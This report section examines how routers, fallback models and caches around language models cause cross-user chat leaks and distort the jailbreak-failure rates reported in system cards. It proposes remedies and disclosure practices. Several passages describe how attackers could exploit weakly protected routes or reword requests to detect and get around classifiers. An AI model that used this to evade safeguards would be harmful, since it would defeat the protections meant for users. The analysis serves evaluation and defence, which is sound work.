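Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters, and users often tell them very personal things. In December 2024, many users reported that the site had signed them into a stranger's account. Tangermann quoted several of them in *Controversial Chatbot Company Character.AI Appears to Have Accidentally Let Users See Each* and got the company to confirm that something had gone wrong.

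Character.AI later gave more details, which are summarized in *Character.AI Discloses Brief User Data Exposure Incident* (Kim, 2024). The exposure happened while the company was updating the list of featured characters on its homepage. It lasted about ten minutes and affected less than 0.01 percent of users. Others could see an affected user's username, profile, characters, voices or chats, though usually only one of these. Most people whose chats leaked had only the first page of one conversation exposed.

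The small percentage may be a share of all users, most of whom weren't online during those ten minutes. If 1 percent of users were online, up to one in 100 of those people could have been affected. The ChatGPT figure counted only active subscribers, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

Character.AI said it had changed its procedures for updating critical systems, but Kim's summary gives no technical cause. Many users reported seeing the same account, belonging to someone called Adrian. Some reportedly tried to delete it and deleted their own accounts instead. If so, the servers still identified these users correctly and were only displaying the wrong person's information. This could happen if a stored copy of Adrian's page was sent to many visitors. The ChatGPT bug passed each leftover reply to a single request, so it would not explain why many users saw the same account.

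Private chats can also leak to people outside the service. UpGuard's *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* describes 117 badly configured servers that their operators had left unprotected, exposing people's prompts to the open internet. In the ChatGPT and Character.AI incidents, by contrast, people received other users' private data while using the products normally.

### Reports during a Claude outage in June 2026

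In early June 2026, an outage hit Claude's apps, its API and Claude Code. Several developers wrote on X that they had received answers meant for other people, according to 新智元's Chinese technology article *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026). One screenshot showed Claude writing an article about sports in Colombia, unrelated to the user's request. Another user said he had checked his code and ruled it out as the cause. The security blog cside had seen similar reports but declined to publish the screenshots because they might contain other customers' prompts.

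新智元 describes this as a suspected leak, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed it. The number of similar reports during a known outage makes a fault in the serving stack plausible. But an unrelated answer is weak evidence that the user received another customer's response, because a model can generate an unrelated answer without such a fault.

### Telling a leak from an invention

Language models can write convincing answers to questions that nobody asked. If a fault drops the user's message or formats it badly, as vLLM did with prompts for Kimi K2, the model may continue with whatever text seems likely. A user who saw an invented question and its answer might well think both came from a stranger.

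Language Log's *New AI Pal problems* (2025) discusses nonsensical Character.AI replies from January 2025 that mixed random English words with Turkish, German and Arabic. These are unlikely to have been good answers sent to the wrong people. A fault in generating the text explains them better, as it does the Thai words that appeared in Claude's English answers in 2025.

Where the strange text appears can help distinguish a leak from something the model invented. The model writes the replies in a chat, but the server fetches the list of past conversations and the billing page from storage. ChatGPT users who saw unfamiliar titles in their history therefore had good reason to suspect a leak even before OpenAI explained it. The developers in the Claude outage saw the strange text in the replies themselves, which the model could have invented.

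Other evidence varies in strength:

| Evidence | How much it shows |
|---|---|
| A fluent answer on an unrelated subject | Little, because a model could have invented it |
| A real person's name or address | More, unless the details are public and the model could have learned them in training |
| Another customer has the same long text in their history, from the same minute | A great deal |
| Server logs show that the answer belonged to another account's request | Confirms the leak |

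The customer who receives the text can rarely obtain the last two kinds of evidence, because they don't know whom to ask and only the operator has the logs. Publishing the text to find its owner could spread the private information further.

A tester with two accounts can get much stronger evidence by placing a random string in one and watching for it in the other. There are about 95 quadrillion strings of 12 lowercase letters, so a model would almost never produce the right one by chance. If the string did appear, the tester would still need to rule out a false hit in a semantic cache.

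### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

The ChatGPT bug occurred only when a user's request was canceled at a particular moment and another user's request used the same connection. A typical model evaluation sends prompts from one account and waits for every answer, so it rarely creates these conditions.

Suppose one request in 100,000 leaves a reply behind. A benchmark of 1,000 requests would have about a 1 percent chance of triggering the fault. A service handling 10 million requests an hour would trigger it about 100 times an hour. If the benchmark had a server to itself, any leftover reply would also belong to the tester's own account, so it wouldn't look like a leak.

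Heavy traffic can make each request more likely to trigger the fault, as well as increasing the number of requests. When a busy server takes longer to reply, each request spends longer in the state where a cancellation does damage. Users are also more likely to give up and reload the page, which creates more cancellations.

Testers may also discard evidence of a fault. Most of the corrupted connections in ChatGPT produced errors, and evaluation software often retries failed requests automatically. If the retry returned a correct answer, the final score would not reflect the problem.

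Tests of the serving software can also miss such faults if they involve too little traffic. OpenAI said a separate ChatGPT outage began when it moved the service to a new group of Redis servers with the wrong connection limit. The company had tried the new servers on a test system and with a small share of users, and had written live data to the old and new servers at the same time. None of this revealed the mistake because there were too few connections to reach the limit.

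## How evaluations and system cards can account for the serving stack

Most results in system cards describe a model on its own, and the tests that included other parts of the serving stack are easy to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports results from "an offline setting" except where noted. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI defined an offline evaluation as a test of how the model responds to fixed messages prepared in advance. Such a test normally leaves out routers, usage limits and caches.

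### Which system the cards describe

Developers also use results from one setting as evidence about another. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but does more computation in parallel before it answers. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. It made the same argument for GPT-5 and did not rerun its safety evaluations on the Pro version.

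Shared weights are a good reason to expect similar refusals but a weaker reason to expect similar ability at dangerous tasks, because the extra computation is meant to solve harder problems. OpenAI's newer policy is therefore an improvement, but readers still have to check which setting each result covers.

Three cards from 2026 included different parts of the deployed system:

| Card | What most safety tests covered | Tests closer to the deployed system |
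|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | The model offline | Estimates from real conversations, without the other safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | The model without production safeguards | Self-harm and violence conversations with an added safeguard; tests for users under 18 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Mythos 5.1 | Harmful requests on the Claude website; an audit with classifiers and fallback |

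The added safeguard in the Astra tests combines warning signs from several of a user's conversations, so it has nothing to combine if a test starts each conversation in an account with no earlier conversations.

Anthropic tested the Mythos 5.1 configuration to learn what the model can do and the Fable 5.1 configuration to learn what the public receives. The company states which one it used for each test, which takes little effort and which other developers could copy.

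Even a careful label can be wrong. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three places. Anyone who copied the figures on the first day could have credited Fable's results to Mythos, the less restricted model. Anthropic also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best in a simulated vending business, from maximum to high.

Adding one part of the serving stack can noticeably change an evaluation's result. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's underlying model on the Claude website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. Companies that build products on the API write their own instructions, so their users may not get the same benefit.

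Anthropic tested Opus 5.5's conduct as an agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production." Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often. This shows that the model has become more willing to help. Whether the product has become easier to misuse also depends on how many of those malicious requests the production safeguards would have stopped.

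Refusals can also depend on the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The same weights can therefore have two refusal rates, and tests from an ordinary account don't measure the rate for flagged users.

The newest releases add more settings to label. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), customers can pay extra for a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. A faster mode may well give answers as safe as the standard mode's, but a short comparison of the two would be better evidence of that than their shared model name.

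### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI's method comes closer to ordinary use without exposing users to an untested model. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking and removed identifying details. It had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer for each conversation, and an automated system labeled the results. From these labels, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, or one in 1,800, would be marked as potentially breaking its harassment policy.

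That estimate covers the model alone. OpenAI expects a lower rate in the product because other safeguards will stop some of the bad answers. This assumption is reasonable for a filter that blocks answers, but less so for one that hands the conversation to another model, since Anthropic found that fallback made some of its own scores slightly worse.

OpenAI also ran the procedure with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model that had written the original answers. The new answers should have had about the same rate of problems as the originals, but the rates differed. OpenAI calls its method experimental and takes this difference as evidence that the method is biased. It says the conditions of a real conversation are difficult to reconstruct, and it suspects that removing identifying details caused false alarms in a related test for invented facts.

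The serving stack could also account for part of the difference, because the original answers came from the live product and the new ones did not. If OpenAI could separate the stack's effect from errors in the method, it could directly measure how much the stack changes a model's behavior.

The same procedure could test a switch between models, although OpenAI doesn't describe using it for this. A developer would collect conversations in which a switch occurred, cut each one off just before the switch, and have the fallback model write the next answer. In OpenAI's procedure, GPT-5.5 continued conversations that another model had begun, as a fallback model must. The test would also use requests that had triggered a switch, rather than ones a tester had invented.

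Agents are harder to test in this way because they change files and use outside services. For internal coding tasks, OpenAI built a simulator that supplies plausible tool results without running the tools. The simulations were convincing enough that a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose correctly only 52.5 percent of the time.

In these tests, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking each showed misbehavior at the second-highest of five severity levels in 0.01 percent of cases, and neither reached the highest. OpenAI considers the results more informative about risk inside the company than among its customers, who use the model for different work.

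### What laws and reporting standards require

The legal rules for reporting on advanced models are new, and lawmakers wrote them mainly about models, not the systems around them.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce those rules began in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign that chapter agree to test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including the software and tools around it, and to assess how well their safeguards work.

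They also agree to update their report to the EU's AI Office if their case for considering the risks acceptable has been "materially undermined," for example by a major change in how the model fits into other systems. A new fallback model might count as such a change, depending on how different it is and how much traffic it receives.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model." Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and they can include all this information in a system card.

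Retraining a router doesn't modify either of the models it chooses between, so it probably wouldn't require a new report under that wording. The focus on catastrophic risk also leaves out many of the failures that caches and routers cause, such as an outdated medical answer. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers both the California law and the EU Code.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it is close to California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Neither deadline would apply to most serving faults, because both laws count only serious events as safety incidents.

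STREAM, a voluntary standard for chemical and biological evaluations that researchers proposed in 2025, is more specific about the test itself. Developers who follow it report the exact version of the model they tested and which safeguards were active, but they don't have to report how many users receive that version with those safeguards. None of these four documents specifically requires a developer to publish how often a router or fallback changes which model responds.

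### What two model scores imply about a system

The GPT-5 card shows how much a missing routing figure can matter. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests and measured how often each model answered safely. For requests about nonviolent crime, OpenAI's results show that the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answered unsafely 0.5 percent of the time, and the fast model, gpt-5-main, did so 6.6 percent of the time.

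If the router had chosen between them without regard to the prompt, the combined failure rate would have been between those two figures:

failure rate = s × 0.5% + (1 − s) × 6.6%

Here s is the share of prompts that go to the reasoning model. OpenAI did not publish it. Suppose it was 7 percent, the reported share of free users who used reasoning models after the router arrived. That figure counted people, not prompts, so it is only a convenient assumption. The result is

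0.07 × 0.5% + 0.93 × 6.6% = 6.2%

The same calculation for all four groups of jailbreak prompts gives:

| Subject of the request | Reasoning model fails | Fast model fails | Combined, if 7% go to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% | 3.1% |

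A reader who saw only the reasoning model's score for nonviolent crime would underestimate the combined rate by a factor of 12. All of these prompts were deliberate attacks, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

The weighted average has a more basic problem, which is that a router does look at the prompt. Imagine 1,000 of the nonviolent crime prompts. The fast model would fail on 66 of them, and the router sends 70 to the reasoning model. The result depends on which 70 it sends:

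| Prompts sent to the reasoning model | Fast-model failures avoided | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 at random | About 5 | 6.2% |
| 70 that include half of those the fast model fails on | 33 | 3.3% |
| 70 that the fast model would have handled safely | 0 | 6.6% |

These figures assume that the reasoning model fails on 0.5 percent of whatever prompts it receives. Without that assumption, the range is even wider. If the two models fail on different prompts, a perfect router could send each prompt to the model that handles it safely, and the failure rate would be zero. The worst possible router would send the reasoning model the five prompts it fails on and the fast model the 66 it fails on. The system would then fail on 7.1 percent of the prompts, more than either model alone.

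A developer could publish the same two model scores and the same 7 percent for any of these systems. It is hard to guess which of them a real router would resemble, because the routers that Kassem and colleagues tested sent from 4 to 69 percent of harmful prompts to the stronger model.

A developer could easily replace the guess with a measurement. It already has both models' answers to every test prompt, so it only has to run the prompts through the router and count the answer from whichever model the router picks. RouterBench uses stored answers this way to compare accuracy, and a developer could do the same for safety. This method works for single messages, but in a longer conversation each answer affects what the user writes next, so the developer has to test the whole system live.

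Even a correct average can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several turns count Astra as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. By that standard, the weakest model an attacker can reach matters more than the average, even if that model answers very few requests.

### What each remedy would catch

**Testing each route** would mean putting every model that users can reach through the same safety tests, including the mini models that take over at usage limits. OpenAI has done part of this for GPT-5's smaller models, and in September 2026 it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card. Judging from how fallback works, it would also be useful to start some tests in the middle of a conversation or an unfinished answer. Testing each route would catch an unsafe fallback model, but not a router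 that sends that model the wrong requests.

**Test the system end to end.** *RADE* recommends this, and Anthropic's audits with fallback switched on are the most detailed published examples.

In the September audit, Anthropic also ran Mythos 5.1 behind classifiers that could stop it but not pass the conversation to another model. Comparing this with Fable 5.1 could help separate the effect of blocking from that of switching. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers, and their absence made its score for forbidden hacking slightly worse.

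**Developers should publish how often each model answers.** Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gave the average share of sessions in which the safeguards triggered. That is more than OpenAI had published about the GPT-5 router, but not enough to calculate a failure rate. The jailbreak example suggests that developers should publish the share for each group of test prompts as well as for all traffic. For agents, the share of the work each model did would be more informative than the share of sessions that switched models.

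**Every response should name the model that produced it.** Claude's apps already do this, and UK AISI's Inspect software logs the model's name for evaluators. Such a label would have exposed the silent rerouting in Codex, but not Anthropic's server faults.

A fuller label could also give the model's version, its effort level and whether the answer came from a cache. This suggestion is an inference from the cases where a name alone wasn't enough. Most people would never read the extra details, but a program could record them, and a user who got a strange answer could include them in a complaint.

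Developers should retest a model after changing how it is served. Anthropic has promised to do this for changes to Claude Code's system prompt. OpenAI already reruns old jailbreaks on new models to check that they no longer work. It would be a small step to rerun them when the model stays the same but the chips, precision or chat template change.

Developers can also change a model's behavior by editing only its instructions. OpenAI puts GPT-5.5's rules about when to ask a user for confirmation in the system message, which OpenAI says lets it correct problems quickly. Developers who use the API can adjust these rules for their own products. An edit that makes an agent ask less often before deleting a file deserves testing, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

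After a safety fix, operators should delete cached answers from the old version of the model. Alternatively, they could store the model's version with each answer and stop returning answers from old versions. This recommendation is an inference from how semantic caches work, not a published proposal.

Clearing the whole cache is safer than deleting only the affected answers, because semantic caches are unreliable at identifying which stored questions concern the same subject. The main drawback is a temporary loss of savings, since the model has to answer more questions. The developer may also have to tell customers about the fix, because many of them run their own caches.

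| Remedy | Failure it would catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test each route | A fallback model that refuses too little | A router that chooses badly |
| Test end to end | Harmful requests sent to a weaker model | Rare faults and leaks between accounts |
| Publish how often each model answers | A good score from a model that few users reach | A damaged copy of the right model |
| Name the answering model | Silent rerouting | Hidden changes to the model's answer |
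| Retest after serving changes | Harm from quantization, templates or new instructions | Faults that appear only under heavy traffic |
| Clear caches after a fix | Unsafe answers from the old version | False hits among new answers |

None of the six would reliably find a shared prompt cache or a mix-up like ChatGPT's in 2023. Finding either requires tests with at least two accounts.

### Cost and the number of combinations

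Developers already spend a great deal on testing, but including the serving stack may not cost much more. Anthropic's September audit with fallback added less than a fifth to the number of investigations in the main audit. A small company that rents a model can't afford an audit like that, but it could start by checking a few hundred requests from its own logs.

A long chapter on routing, added to a system card, might go mostly unread because readers have limited time. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the Fable 5 card at 319 pages and passed quickly over the parts that had changed little since earlier cards. A table at the front would be more useful. For each way of reaching the model, it could list what could answer, which safeguards were on and which results applied.

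The number of combinations is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a product has three models, four effort levels, two age groups and two kinds of account. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, so testing 1,000 prompts in every combination would require 48,000 answers. A cache that can be on or off would double the total.

Software testers often deal with this by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. In the example, 12 well-chosen combinations are enough to cover every pair, such as each model at each effort level and each model with each age group. That would reduce the test to 12,000 answers. Developers could then add the combinations that receive the most traffic and those where a failure would do the most harm, such as teenagers talking to a fallback model about self-harm.

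Testing conditions in pairs can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, as Anthropic's compiler fault did in 2025. Monitoring live answers would be a better defense against such faults.

### Constant change

Serving stacks change much faster than developers can write system cards. In spring 2026, Claude Code with its default settings went through six states in less than seven weeks. A card that described the first state would have been wrong by the end of the month.

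Some of the changes are planned. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5's safeguards a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works to make them stop fewer harmless requests. Any measurement of how often the safeguards intervened at launch will be outdated once the company narrows the margin.

Developers have begun to revise system cards after publishing them. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card the day after publication to describe safeguards for the API. It added six entries to the Astra card's change log within four weeks, including one for a new product, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the page that collects its cards, also lists separate October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

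These revisions mostly concern new models, new products and corrected results. A change log could also record when a developer replaces a fallback model or retrains a router, along with the date and what the developer retested. Evaluators could then tell whether two scores from different months came from the same system, even if the developer published no new results.

A full evaluation after every change would be impractical, but a short test with a fixed set of prompts can catch large problems. If a system normally gives unsafe answers to 10 of 1,000 prompts, chance is an unlikely explanation for a rise to 30 after a change, but it could easily explain a rise to 15. The developer could run the short test after every change, and the full evaluation when the short test gives a suspicious result or when many small changes have accumulated.

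### Disclosure and attackers

The objection that disclosure helps attackers is partly right. If a developer publishes that one kind of request goes to a weakly protected model, people will try to disguise their requests as that kind. If a label names the model that answered, an attacker can also see that a classifier has intervened, then reword the request and check whether the label changes. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding its original safeguard against frontier model development.

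Keeping a switch to another model secret protects less than it seems to. Attackers could learn from disclosure that a request was flagged, but they learn the same thing from an open refusal, which developers accept. Someone looking for a switch can also notice it from the writing style, speed and quality of the answers. Secrecy is most likely to mislead ordinary users and honest evaluators, because they aren't looking.

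Developers can also publish results without revealing how to exploit the system. For example, reporting that a fallback model wrote 4 percent of answers and failed 2 percent of a safety test gives an attacker little help. The classifier's threshold, the exact wording that triggers it and the router's training data would help an attacker much more, and customers don't need them.

A developer can also publish a combined failure rate without revealing where the failures are. If one route has a serious weakness that hasn't been fixed, the developer can give the details to a government institute or an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement and publish them after the repair. California's law already takes an approach that would work for routing. It allows developers to remove material from their public reports to protect security or trade secrets, provided they describe what they removed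 and why, as far as those concerns permit.
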